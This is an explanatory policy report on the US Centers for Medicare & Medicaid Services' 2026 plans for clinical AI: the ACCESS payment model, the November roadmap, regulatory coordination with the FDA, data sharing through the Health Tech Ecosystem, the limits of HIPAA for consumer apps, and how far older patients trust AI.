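# The CMS agenda for AI in clinical care, as set out at the CTA event of September 2026

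## What does CMS do, and how does it differ from the FDA?

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the US federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It also oversees Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. On 9 September 2026, CMS deputy administrator Stephanie Carlton described the agency's plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care at a Washington event hosted by the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade body for technology companies. An FDA official spoke the same day, and Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* (2026) reported a tense discussion about AI that acts without a doctor.

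The plans concern clinical AI, which is software that informs, recommends or carries out care. CMS also uses AI to review claims, but that was not the subject of the event. In its WISeR test, for example, technology companies help check whether certain services qualify for Medicare payment.

### Whom CMS covers

People on Medicare choose between Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, and Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer under contract with CMS provides the coverage. Each state runs its own Medicaid program under federal rules and shares the cost with the federal government. A smaller program, CHIP, covers children in families with modest incomes.

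In 2025 Medicare had 69.4 million members in an average month, 34.0 million of them in Original Medicare, according to CMS (2026). Medicaid and CHIP had 78.8 million. Close to 9 million people have both Medicare and full Medicaid benefits, so the programs covered about 140 million people in 2025, or two in five Americans. CMS's AI web page gives a combined figure of more than 150 million, which now looks too high. ACA Signups' *CMS posts April 2026 Medicare data; 70.3 million total* shows Medicare still growing slowly, but Medicaid has shrunk since 2025. ACA Signups reports an official count of 72.9 million people in Medicaid and CHIP for July 2026.

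Medicare and Medicaid together paid for nearly 39 percent of the $5.3 trillion that the United States spent on health in 2024. CMS projects that Medicare will grow from 69 million members and about $1.2 trillion in spending in 2025 to 78 million members and $2.1 trillion in 2032. Mark Atalla of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CMS and the FDA, gave this projection at a June 2026 briefing, transcribed in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Membership would rise by 13 percent and spending by 75 percent, so most of the increase would come from higher spending per member. This explains why health officials so often call AI "deflationary". Atalla's evidence that AI would lower spending was limited to a study in which an AI coach for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human coach. The study's finding was about quality, and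 Atalla gave no figure for savings.

CMS decisions also affect people the agency does not insure. Private insurers negotiate fees with doctors, and many start from Medicare's price list. The economists Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb measured the effect in *In the Shadow of a Giant* (2017), using a large change in what Medicare paid for surgery relative to other medical care. When Medicare raised a fee by $1.00, the corresponding private price rose by $1.16. They argue in a post for LSE that bargaining and billing are expensive, and a ready-made list gives insurers and doctors a common starting point. But Clemens, Gottlieb and Molnár found in *Do Health Insurers Innovate* (2017) that a quarter of physician services in their data, and 45 percent of the spending, departed from the Medicare benchmark, which suggests that insurers put more effort into setting prices for expensive services.

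Insurers decide whether to pay for a technology separately from how much to pay, and there is less evidence on the first decision. *Coverage of health care technology*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, reports that, in data on 47 devices, private plans mostly declined to cover the 12 that Medicare did not cover, though they did not always follow Medicare. In February 2026, plans with 165 million members pledged to align their payments for technology-supported care with ACCESS, CMS's new payment test for chronic care, according to CMS's *Innovation Insight* (2026). They have until 2028 to do so, and Manatt's *From Pledge to Practice* notes that each plan decides for itself how.

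### Four powers over one blood-pressure tool

Suppose a company builds an app that reads a patient's home blood-pressure cuff and calculates a new dose of medicine when the readings stay high. Four sets of authorities have a say over the app, and permission from one does not bind the others.

The FDA decides whether the company may market the app as a medical device. Its authority covers only software that meets the legal definition of a device, which Congress has narrowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024) lists the exemptions, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to a disease, and software that gives a health professional recommendations whose basis the professional can review independently. An app that only encouraged users to walk more would probably fall outside the FDA's authority. The company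 could argue for the second exemption if the app sent its suggested dose to a doctor, together with the readings and the treatment guideline behind it, but not if the app told the patient directly what dose to take.

The FDA had authorized about 950 AI devices by August 2024, most of them in radiology. Most AI devices fall into the FDA's moderate-risk class, and their makers usually have to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If there is no such product, a company can use a separate route for new types of device. A maker can often show equivalence without showing that the product improves patients' health, which is one reason a payer may want more evidence than the FDA did.

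CMS decides whether Medicare will pay, and on what terms. To be covered, an app must fit a benefit category that Congress has written into law, not be excluded by law, and be "reasonable and necessary". That means it is appropriate enough for diagnosing or treating a patient's illness or injury to justify Medicare's paying for it. HHS makes this judgment nationally, or regional contractors make it locally, based on published research, the views of medical societies and public comment.

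AI has no benefit category of its own, and the Congressional Research Service notes that using it in a covered treatment generally doesn't change the payment. A doctor would therefore usually earn the same fee for a visit whether or not they consulted the blood-pressure app. The company could also apply to join ACCESS, which pays for managing high blood pressure according to results.

State governments license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and state law determines who may prescribe. The app raises few problems under state law as long as a licensed clinician approves each new dose. For the software to change a prescription by itself, state law must allow it, whatever the FDA and CMS have decided. Utah is already testing AI that handles prescription refills.

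HHS's job is to keep its agencies from working against each other, under a policy officials call "OneHHS". It doesn't issue a permit for the app, but one of its offices, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), writes rules on how medical record systems share data. The app depends on those rules because it must know what else the patient takes to choose a dose safely.

### Paying for each service, and testing alternatives

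Original Medicare is a fee-for-service system, which pays a set amount for each visit, test, procedure or hospital stay, whatever the result for the patient. Software fits badly into such a system. Many fees reflect the time a clinician spends, so a practice that buys a tool to save time may reduce its own income. A new fee for each use of the tool would create the opposite problem, because its maker would gain even from use that doesn't help patients.

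HHS took a harsher view in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), writing that fee-for-service coverage decisions are slow, that paying for innovations rarely lowers net spending, and that waste and fraud have produced "massive spending bubbles" around particular products. It argued that a payer who bears the long-term cost of a person's health has a built-in incentive to promote the highest-value treatments. The notice gives no figures for these claims and reads partly as a statement of policy preference, though the argument about incentives holds without them.

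CMS cannot replace fee-for-service on its own, because Congress wrote much of it into law. But it can test other ways of paying for care through the CMS Innovation Center, which Congress created in 2010 and which may waive ordinary Medicare payment rules for these tests. The law requires the Center to evaluate every model it tests, according to *ACCESS Unlocked*, by the consultancy Manatt. For ACCESS, CMS may randomly assign a small share of the people who try to enroll to a control group that keeps its regular Medicare services, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. If a model saves money without harming quality, or improves quality without raising spending, HHS can extend it nationwide without a new act of Congress.

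Health Capital Topics' *CMS Innovation Center Announces Six New Payment Models* lists six tests of payment models that the CMS Innovation Center announced between December 2025 and January 2026. Some are voluntary for providers and others are mandatory. One of the six, ACCESS, covers only people in Original Medicare. It leaves out the 35 million people in private Medicare plans, a figure from KFF's *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, although those plans may set up something similar.

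### What the CTA's members stand to gain

The CTA represents more than 1,200 companies, four-fifths of them small businesses and startups. Its health members sell products such as glucose monitors, wearables and systems for monitoring patients at home. A Medicare decision to pay for these products is worth a great deal to them because the program is large and private insurers may follow.

Much of the comment letter that CTA (2026) sent to HHS in February is about payment. Medicare's formula for physician fees treats software as an indirect cost, like office expenses, and the CTA wants Medicare to pay for FDA-authorized AI tools as medical devices. CMS has been asking for views on this question since 2018, and the CTA is clearly losing patience. The association also wants CMS to drop billing codes that depend on clinicians' time.

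The rest of the letter is mostly about rules. By the CTA's count, state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and 145 became law. The association wants a single federal framework instead of differing state laws. It asks HHS to draw a clear line between what the FDA oversees and what ONC oversees. It also invites HHS to use the CTA's own technical standards, five of which cover health AI. That would reduce duplicated work, but it would also let an industry body help write the tests its members must pass.

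Some of the evidence in the letter needs the same caution. The CTA states that clinical AI can improve disease detection "by as much as 81.5%" and speed up treatment by as much as 90 percent, but it attributes this to "industry leaders" without naming a study. In the CTA's own 2025 research, health professionals trusted AI more with documentation, and with diagnosis under human oversight, than with high-stakes judgments. They worried that relying on it would weaken clinical skill, but most were optimistic about the technology.

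### The request for information and the June priorities

The CTA was responding to a request for information that HHS announced on 19 December 2025. Such a request formally invites public comment and does not commit the government to anything. HHS asked how it could use regulation, reimbursement, and research and development to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The full notice in the Federal Register listed ten questions, with responses due by 23 February 2026. The questions covered what was holding companies back, which payment rules to change, where AI tools had fallen short of expectations, and what worried patients. Two dealt with AI software that is not a medical device, which the FDA does not review. HHS asked what legal problems such software raises, including liability, and how best to evaluate it before and after it goes into use.

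HHS received more than 7,000 comments, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*. Olsen's (2026) *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* reports that health care organizations wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, help them implement and govern AI, and help them evaluate products. At the June briefing, HHS adopted those requests as its three priorities: coordination, adoption support, and evaluation and benchmarking.

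Arman Sharma, the department's deputy chief AI officer, conceded that parts of government too often do not talk to each other, which is why coordination is a priority. Adoption support is another because, even with good regulation and payment, a clinic would still have to fit a tool into its routines. Evaluation raises the question of what makes an AI tool clinically good. Sharma called this question more fundamental, but the HHS transcript contains no answer to it.

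The most concrete project at the briefing came from ARPA-H, the HHS agency that funds high-risk medical research. It is paying teams to build an AI agent for people with heart failure. The program manager, cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants the agent to do everything a clinician can do over the phone, including diagnosing patients and prescribing new drugs. Other teams will build software to help humans supervise the agent, and health systems will test it in randomized trials. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, promised that the FDA would publish ideas for comment "in very short order", and a discussion paper on generative AI devices followed in August.

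None of the June priorities concerns payment, although the CTA had named inadequate reimbursement among the main barriers to adoption and HHS had listed reimbursement as one of its three instruments. Thomas Keane, the national coordinator for health IT, told the audience at the start that the session would cover regulation and research, and nobody from CMS gave a presentation. Carlton addressed payment at the CTA event eleven weeks later.

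## What did officials announce at the CTA event, and what followed?

On 9 September, Carlton outlined CMS's strategy for clinical AI, hinted that the agency would soon expand ACCESS, and asked for advice on questions that CMS had not settled. She announced no new rule or payment. The ACCESS expansion came a week later. In November, CMS published an eight-page roadmap for AI in health care that went further than Carlton had on how to judge such AI and what Medicare might pay for.

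### The speakers

The event fell in the middle of CTA Health Week, three days of meetings in Washington that CTA organized for people from health care, technology, government and universities. CTA and the Congressional Digital Health Caucus had scheduled a lunchtime briefing on AI for the day before, in a House office building. The invitation, CTA's *The Future of Health AI*, lists responsible use, data sharing and effects on the workforce as topics. CTA was therefore seeking support from both Congress and the agencies that week. It needs both because CMS can change some payment rules by itself, but replacing state AI laws with a single federal framework would probably take an act of Congress.

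Abramson spoke for the FDA on a panel of health officials. He said he was "absolutely confident" that the FDA would change the evidence it requires for generative AI (AI that produces open-ended output such as text), because the current review process is a poor fit for such AI. That was a firmer prediction than any Carlton made about CMS.

The speakers from outside government included John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, and Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past AMA president who now works for Aidoc, which sells clinical AI. Laura Adams, a senior adviser at the National Academy of Medicine, and Marc Paradis, who founded SIYOM Consulting, also took part. They disagreed about how much evidence AI needs and when a doctor should check its work.

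### A chief clinical AI officer

Until May 2026 Carlton was both deputy administrator and chief of staff at CMS. That month Mehmet Oz, the CMS administrator, gave the chief of staff job to Rebekah Armstrong, according to Bloomberg's *Mehmet Oz Shuffles Leadership at Medicare and Medicaid Agency* (2026). Carlton stayed on as deputy administrator. Becker's Hospital Review's *Dr. Oz taps new CMS chief of staff* reported that her work would include clinical AI and modernizing Medicaid's quality measures. By September she also held the newly created title of chief clinical AI officer.

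Carlton has been a labor and delivery nurse, a Republican staff member on the Senate Finance Committee who led work on Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, and a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. Her biography in CMS's *Office of the Administrator* lists the new title but no duties, staff or budget for it.

Carlton oversees only part of CMS's work on AI. The agency set up an Office of Health Technology and Products on 9 June, according to Hooper Lundy's *CMS Announces New Technology Office*. The office directs AI implementation, interoperability (the ability of different record systems and apps to exchange and use health data) and digital products across Medicare, Medicaid and CHIP. It has more than 90 responsibilities in eight divisions, according to MarketScale's *CMS centralizes AI and interoperability under a new office*. Amy Gleason, a deputy administrator, heads the office. Carlton seems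 to lead on policy for AI in patient care, while Gleason's office builds and runs the technology. But the two jobs overlap, because Carlton's strategy relies on the data sharing that Gleason oversees.

### The four pillars

Carlton said the strategy had four pillars: building public trust, expanding data sharing and interoperability, creating clearer paths to market and regulation, and working out how to pay for AI. On 9 September, CMS had working programs under two of them, data sharing and payment.

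Carlton was vaguest about public trust, and Fierce Healthcare reports no specific measure for it. Other officials had mostly explained why trust matters. In June, Sharma of HHS called it "the only thing that will lead to responsible but also effective adoption", according to GovCIO Media. Nextgov's *AI ‘nihilism’ is a barrier to better health care, CMS lead says* (2026) reported that Oz had argued in March that clinicians should do more to answer patients' distrust of AI. Oz also disclosed that CMS had discussed introducing an AI agent, a tool that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, "for every beneficiary". That discussion doesn't commit CMS to introducing one, but if it went ahead, it would have to earn patients' trust in its own product as well as in those it pays for.

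CMS had already launched the Health Tech Ecosystem, a voluntary pledge to make health data easier to exchange, in July 2025. More than 600 organizations joined within about six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS wants to speed up tech innovation and AI for patients*. For 2026, the agency aimed to promote a common framework for interoperability and to increase the supply of apps that help people on Medicare manage diabetes and obesity, talk to an AI assistant, or check in at a clinic without paper forms. Carlton's strategy includes this work and, as far as coverage of her remarks shows, adds nothing to it.

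CMS has less control over the path to market, which the FDA largely oversees, and Carlton mainly committed to coordinating in this area. She noted that companies are moving from wellness apps and software that advises clinicians to AI with riskier functions, and she pointed to state pilot programs as one way to evaluate them. She described CMS's role as determining which health outcomes to monitor once a tool is in use.

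CMS had made its largest decision on payment, which was also the subject on which Carlton left the most open. ACCESS had started in July, with more than 150 organizations accepted for the launch, and it pays for technology used to treat diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease, obesity, depression and anxiety. Carlton confirmed that CMS was working on more tracks, its term for the groups of conditions in ACCESS, and would keep tying payment to patients' outcomes. Beyond ACCESS, she mostly raised questions, including when Medicare should pay for AI at all. She distinguished between what general apps offer, which the leading AI models "make available quite cheaply", and software that performs a medical function and is reasonable and necessary for care.

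That distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. If the app that reads a patient's blood-pressure cuff only explains the readings and suggests eating less salt, a general chatbot can do much the same for little or no money, and Medicare would have a weak reason to pay. If the app calculates a new dose of medicine, it clearly performs a medical function. So the tools with the best claim to payment under Carlton's test will often be those that can do the most harm when they are wrong. And as general models improve, they will cheaply provide more of what specialized apps offer today, so CMS would have to keep revising which apps qualify for payment.

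### Outcomes, reporting and costs

Carlton said CMS was developing "a bit of a framework" for evaluating outcomes and asked the audience for input. In her view, which outcomes to measure depends on whether a payment model covers primary care, specialty care or the total cost of care, meaning everything Medicare spends on a patient. A model limited to high blood pressure could evaluate the blood-pressure app by how many patients reach a healthy reading. A primary care model might also track whether those patients get their vaccines and cancer screening. A model based on total cost would include their hospital stays and specialist visits. An app could lower blood pressure and still raise total cost, for example by sending too many patients to a cardiologist.

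She said CMS should collect only the data it needs to check that the technology works, does no harm and improves on the care patients get today, and should not create "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". This fits what CMS has been doing elsewhere. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the agency removed 11 quality measures from Medicare Advantage because they did little to help patients tell one plan from another. The agency is also shifting its remaining measures toward clinical outcomes and digital reporting.

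Light reporting would serve some of Carlton's three purposes better than others. A few routine readings from each patient will show whether an app lowers blood pressure. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a tool seriously injured one patient in 2,000, a company that treated 1,000 people would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no such injury. CMS could find the problem only by combining reports from many companies, which would all have to define and record injuries the same way. To show that care has improved, CMS also needs data on similar patients who did not use the tool. CMS would therefore need more than each company's own success rate, though collecting it would not require a large bureaucracy.

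When asked what ACCESS would have achieved by 2028, Carlton said CMS hoped to have seen by December of that year that technology "can have a massively deflationary impact on healthcare costs". She could have meant that CMS hopes to show in a test that technology is able to lower costs, or that it hopes costs will actually have fallen. The first is far more plausible, since December 2028 comes only about two and a half years into a ten-year test. Carlton also said that ACCESS already lets Medicare pay technology companies directly, where it used to pay only clinicians and health facilities. She called this a "paradigm shift".

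Two weeks later, on 23 September, Oz gave a gloomier near-term forecast, warning that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs before lowering them, though he thought the long-term savings would justify it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Oz and Carlton could both be right. Under fee-for-service, AI that helps hospitals and doctors bill for more services raises spending even if Medicare's rules stay the same. ACCESS covers far fewer patients and ties payment to results. Costs could therefore fall for patients in ACCESS, and CMS could then report a successful test in 2028, even as Medicare's total spending rose.

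### From the event to the roadmap

CMS announced the expansion of ACCESS on 16 September. In 2027 the model will cover more conditions, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease that makes breathing difficult) and substance use disorder, and will add help with quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Officials also want other insurers to align with the model (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). ACCESS had been running for less than three months, so CMS cannot have based the decision to expand it on patients' results.

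The roadmap followed in November. In *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, Bettelheim (2026) describes it as part of the administration's most concrete steps so far toward having insurance cover AI as a form of care. CMS told Bettelheim that it intended the roadmap to guide future payment methods. The roadmap is a plan and does not allow companies to bill Medicare.

The roadmap's central idea is a proposed "better than today" standard for the safety and effectiveness of clinical AI in general. CMS would compare an AI tool with the care patients now receive, including the delays and mistakes in that care, and would not expect the tool to be free of error. Carlton had used nearly the same words in her September remarks on reporting.

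This standard is more demanding than the FDA's test of substantial equivalence, because it requires an improvement in care. But it could be easy to meet where care is poor. A patient who waits four months for an appointment may benefit from an app that makes more mistakes than a good doctor, while the same app could worsen care for a patient who already sees a good doctor. CMS would have to decide whether "today" means the average patient's care, the care available in a particular place, or the best current practice.

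CMS would also have to decide what counts as "better" when the results are mixed. The blood-pressure app might bring more patients to a healthy reading but also cause more falls by lowering some patients' pressure too far. Or it might help most patients but do worse for a group that was scarce in its developers' data, and an average could hide either problem.

The roadmap does not require anyone to adopt AI. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy if the evidence supports it. Analysts at Bourne Partners, an investment bank, expect each increase in autonomy to depend on evidence, gradual deployment, human oversight and continued monitoring of performance. This order is sensible, but while a doctor approves every dose the app suggests, the results show only how well the doctor and the app do together, not what would happen if the doctor stopped checking. Researchers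 could compare the app's suggestions with the doctor's final decisions, but someone eventually has to let the software act alone under close watch. The state pilots that Carlton mentioned could supply evidence of how it performs alone.

CMS proposes to base payment on outcomes for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. ACCESS would be one way to do this, and the administration wants to extend it to primary care. CMS also mentioned new kinds of insurance products and a redesign of accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for the cost and quality of a set of patients' care. These groups can keep part of what they save, so they have a reason to buy AI that prevents hospital stays even if Medicare pays no separate fee for the software.

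It is surprising that lifestyle coaching is included after what Carlton said about cheap general apps, since those apps offer coaching too. Payment by outcome partly resolves this, because if Medicare pays only when patients lose weight or lower their blood pressure, it matters less whether the software is special. The risk is that CMS sets the payment far above what the service costs to provide, and a company earns a large margin on a rebranded general model.

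Under the roadmap, the federal government and the states would work as partners to test other ways of paying in Medicaid. CMS also wants national standards so that developers do not face different rules in each state. The CTA had asked for much the same in February. CMS could use what the states learn to write the standards, but the two efforts would conflict if national rules came first and stopped states from trying anything different. CMS would need the agreement of the states or help from Congress to set national rules on who may prescribe.

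In the roadmap, CMS acknowledges that AI systems can "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, that algorithms can be biased, and that systems can have weaknesses in privacy and security. CMS writes that health care must manage these risks actively, but also weigh them against the "delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo". The comparison is fair, since refusing a useful tool also harms patients, but it works only if someone measures both sides. Researchers have studied medical errors and waiting times a good deal, while the harms of a new AI tool are mostly unknown on the day it goes into use.

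### What the roadmap settles and what it leaves open

Of the agenda's pillars, payment advanced the most between September and November. Carlton had asked when Medicare should pay for AI. The roadmap lists four kinds of care in which CMS would do so and says payment should depend on results, but it does not settle how much CMS would pay. In its November payment rules, CMS also recognized software as a medical service for payment purposes. According to Bettelheim, however, CMS officials are still working out what some AI services are worth and have asked the industry for advice.

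On regulation, the roadmap puts Carlton's general remarks in sequence, with lower-risk uses first and more autonomy later, and adds a goal of national standards. It is still unclear what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. The FDA is working on a similar question, and companies will want to know whether a study that satisfies one agency will satisfy the other.

The roadmap's contribution to public trust is its list of risks. An agency that admits AI can be wrong or biased is more believable than one that only promotes it. But patients are unlikely to read an eight-page policy document, and the admission gives them no guidance on what to do when a tool fails them. Bettelheim mentions no new commitment on data sharing, although the rest of the plan depends on data sharing because CMS can't compare AI with today's care without usable records of both.

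The outcomes that Carlton asked for help with in September also remain undecided. "Better than today" requires improvement but doesn't specify which results CMS will count, over what period or compared with which patients, so a company designing a trial now would have to guess.

Bettelheim raises further questions about responsibility and money. If an AI tool makes a mistake, it is unclear whether the doctor, the clinic or the developer is liable, and this gets harder to settle as the doctor's role shrinks. It is also unclear who should be paid when software does work that a clinician used to do. Many Medicare fees reflect the labor involved, so if AI cuts that labor and the fees stay the same, Medicare will pay for work that nobody does. Rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients may lack the money and staff to adopt AI. Their patients often have the most to gain under a better-than-today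 standard, because they have more trouble getting care now.

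## How will patient records reach AI tools, and will patients trust them?

Two of Carlton's four pillars, data sharing and public trust, depend on each other. Most medical records are stored in the computer systems of the hospitals and clinics that created them. An AI tool can use these records only if those systems release them and the patient is willing to share them.

The daughter of Amy Gleason, who leads CMS's work on data sharing, had lived with a debilitating autoimmune disorder for more than ten years when she uploaded 16 years of records into ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested a different illness from the one doctors had diagnosed, which got her into a clinical trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One success is weak evidence of how often a chatbot is right. But she could try it only because the family had kept careful records, and few patients have 16 years of records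 available.

### A voluntary pledge

CMS wants to make records available to any patient's app through the Health Technology Ecosystem, a pledge program it launched in July 2025. More than 60 organizations had signed up at the launch, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. By July 2026 there were more than 800, according to *Centauri Marks First Anniversary of CMS Health Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a press release from Centauri Health Solutions, which participates in the program. Physicians Practice's *7 ways to get your practice ready* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google and the record-system makers Epic and athenahealth among the participants. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed.

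CMS's *Health Tech Ecosystem Categories* lists the duties of each type of member. Makers of record systems must release doctors' notes and scanned documents as well as test results, and send notice of visits and hospital stays within 24 hours. Insurers must share claims. Data networks, which carry requests and records between organizations, must respond to patients' requests. A network certifies its own compliance with the criteria and agrees to a review if there is reason to doubt it, so the number of pledges is a poor measure of how much data is moving.

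The duty to respond is probably the most important change. The United States already had a national exchange system, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), and all its qualified networks had also joined the CMS pledge by December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA vs. CMS-aligned networks for interoperability*. But eHealth Exchange, a large data network, writes that patients' apps have had a way to request records for a decade, and that it sat "dormant" because nobody had to answer. Gleason told Fierce Healthcare that she wants companies to move first and regulators to later turn what works into a minimum standard.

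### From the hospital to the app

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure sees doctors at a hospital and a cardiologist at a separate clinic. She downloads the blood-pressure app and wants it to use her medical history.

The patient first proves her identity through ID.me or CLEAR, two identity companies that work with CMS. The company checks her identity, for example against her driver's license, and gives her a digital credential. Under CMS's *Interoperability Framework*, hospitals on the network must accept that credential without requiring her to log in to their individual patient portals. The check has to be strong because an impostor with her credential could collect her whole medical history at once.

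She then gives the app permission to request her records. This is the main point at which she consents. She will usually also agree to the company's terms at the same time, which cover what it may do with the records afterwards.

The app sends its request to a data network, either directly or through a service that gathers a person's records in one place. HealthEx, one such service, lets people connect their records to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The request must state its purpose, which here is a patient's access to her own information. The network uses a record locator, a kind of index, to find which organizations hold records about her. CMS is building a National Provider Directory that lists these organizations' electronic addresses. According to CMS slides that eHealth Exchange (2025) published, apps pay the networks for access.

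The hospital returns the record in a format called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). FHIR divides a record into small labeled pieces, such as one medicine or one test result, which any software built for FHIR can request and read. Networks must also use common codes for drugs, tests and diagnoses, so that if the hospital and the cardiologist list the same drug under different names, the app can recognize it and avoid counting it twice. Doctors' notes and faxed letters arrive as attached documents. Older software could do little with these, but a language model can read them, which is one reason AI companies want whole records. The network keeps a log of who obtained her data, when and why.

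Finally, the app sends the record to an AI model, which may belong to another company. An app that has joined the pledge as an AI assistant must label the model's answers as AI-generated, distinguish education from clinical guidance, and direct her to a health professional when she needs one.

### Where HIPAA stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, protects a record according to who holds it. It binds most doctors, hospitals and insurers, and the contractors that handle records for them. HIPAA protects the woman's record at the hospital and, generally, while a network carries it for the hospital. It generally stops applying to a copy once that copy reaches an app she chose herself, from a company that does not work for her doctor or insurer.

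CMS therefore requires apps to follow HIPAA only when a HIPAA-covered organization or one of its contractors provides them. If the woman's hospital supplied the same app, HIPAA would protect the data in it. The law would usually also apply if the company treated her under ACCESS, because participants must enroll as Medicare providers or suppliers. The app could look the same in each case, and she might not know which rules applied.

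When HIPAA doesn't cover a patient's records, her privacy depends mainly on the app company's terms, state privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break their privacy promises. The terms may determine whether the company can keep her record after she deletes the app, or use it to train a model. A patient who taps "agree" to get an answer about her blood pressure is probably making a bigger decision than she realizes. Gleeson (2026) reported in *Policy Brief* that HHS issued a final HIPAA rule in November 2026. But Congress decided which kinds of organization HIPAA covers, so HHS can do little by rule about records in an ordinary consumer app.

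CMS offers some protection of its own through the Medicare App Library, a directory on Medicare.gov that it announced in February 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). To be listed, a company must sign the pledge, connect to a network and pass a review by either the Digital Medicine Society or the CARIN Alliance. CMS then checks the company's data sources, legal terms and answers to a "basic security checklist". CMS promises in *Medicare App Library* that either review will cover clinical evidence, but it mentions only privacy, security and data use when it describes the CARIN code. A listing is therefore better evidence that an app handles records responsibly than that it gives good advice.

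Apps also don't have to be in the library to get records, because the framework requires no "special status" to connect to a network. A company that failed the review, or never applied, could still receive the woman's records if she agreed. This prevents CMS or a large hospital from shutting out a new competitor, but it leaves patients to judge unlisted apps on their own.

Some requests do not need the woman's consent, because HIPAA generally lets organizations share records for treatment, payment and certain administrative work. A doctor with a verified identity can obtain nearly everything about her by declaring that the request is for treatment. Insurers, including CMS, can ask for specific measurements such as blood pressure, and for clinical data on a visit that a provider billed in the previous 60 days. CMS could use this access to learn whether patients' health is improving, and it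 would add little to the reporting that Carlton wants to limit.

The networks are vulnerable because they rely heavily on organizations to be honest about why they want a record. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* reports that Epic sued a health information network over alleged misuse of shared records, and that GuardDog Telehealth admitted in a court case involving Epic that it had shared records improperly. An identity check would not stop a real company from giving a false reason, but a log of requests would make false reasons easier to catch.

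### What went live in 2026

CMS wanted the first results of the pledges to reach the public by 31 March 2026. At its launch event on 9 April, it highlighted tools from more than 50 companies, many of them already available or due soon (CMS, 2026). The Medicare App Library opened the same month. In June it listed five apps, with eight more on the way, according to *Digital Health Tools and Technologies* (Ochieng, Cubanski and Neuman, 2026). By October it had about two dozen, according to *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026), a KFF Health News investigation printed in The Gilmer Mirror. This is real but slow progress, given that dozens of companies had pledged to build patient apps.

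The large AI companies moved faster. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic announced ways to connect health records to their chatbots, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March. In July, OpenAI rolled out a health feature in ChatGPT that accepts uploaded test results and medication lists, according to KFF Health News (2026). Patients who upload their own files don't need the CMS networks, but they have to find the files first and repeat the process whenever their records change.

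The harder deadline was 4 July, when four of the framework's criteria took effect. Networks had to provide data through FHIR, attach notes and scanned documents, send alerts about visits, and help locate a patient's records. In a post online by April, eHealth Exchange wrote that no pledged network had yet met all the minimum requirements, largely because working groups were still settling the definitions. CMS celebrated the program's first year in late July. CMS's *Readout* (2026) mentions organizations that fulfilled their commitments, but gives no count of networks that meet the criteria.

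Use of the networks seems to be growing. MedAllies, one of the 21 networks that pledged at the launch, retrieved eight times as many documents for patients in April 2026 as in January, according to Centauri. Centauri doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be from a very low base.

Completeness also matters more than volume to the woman with high blood pressure. If the app receives the hospital's medication list but not the cardiologist's, it could recommend a higher dose without knowing that she takes a second drug that also lowers her blood pressure. A partial record can be more dangerous than none, because an app with no record would have to ask her what she takes. Gleason acknowledged in January that patients might not get all their records right away. CMS has since added projects to the program, including price estimates, appointment booking and matching patients to clinical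 trials. An independent count of how often a request returns a complete record would be more useful at this stage than these additions.

### What older patients think

KFF, a health policy research organization, surveyed US adults in September 2025. Among people aged 65 and over with Medicare, 31 percent trusted AI to access medical records and provide personalized information and advice, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (2026). That included 8 percent who trusted it "a great deal" and 23 percent who trusted it "a fair amount".

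Many older people do use digital health tools. In the same poll, 78 percent of this group had used a health app or website in the past year, and 75 percent had used one to see their records or test results. Nearly two-thirds said it was important for Medicare to offer more apps that help manage chronic conditions with a health care provider's help. The mention of a provider may have influenced this answer. In a separate 2024 national survey, 85 percent of older adults who used wearable devices were willing to share the data with their health care providers.

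KFF's trust question combines reading records with giving advice, so the answers can't show whether people fear for their privacy or doubt the advice. KFF also asked it before most of the new tools existed, and people who have since used a chatbot for their health may have changed their minds.

Answers to other questions in the poll show that privacy is at least part of the problem. Both older people and the wider public worried about how government, technology companies and insurers handle health information. Fewer people worried about hospitals, though half the public still did. A tool provided by a hospital or doctor therefore seems likely to win more trust than one from a technology company, and HIPAA would still apply. CMS's open design makes it easier for patients to choose tools from technology companies, which they trust less.

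Recent events also give people reasons to worry about government. In July, KFF Health News reported that the administration was demanding identifiable records of all emergency room patients from some of the largest health systems. The request came from a small product safety agency and was unrelated to the CMS program, but patients may not make that distinction.

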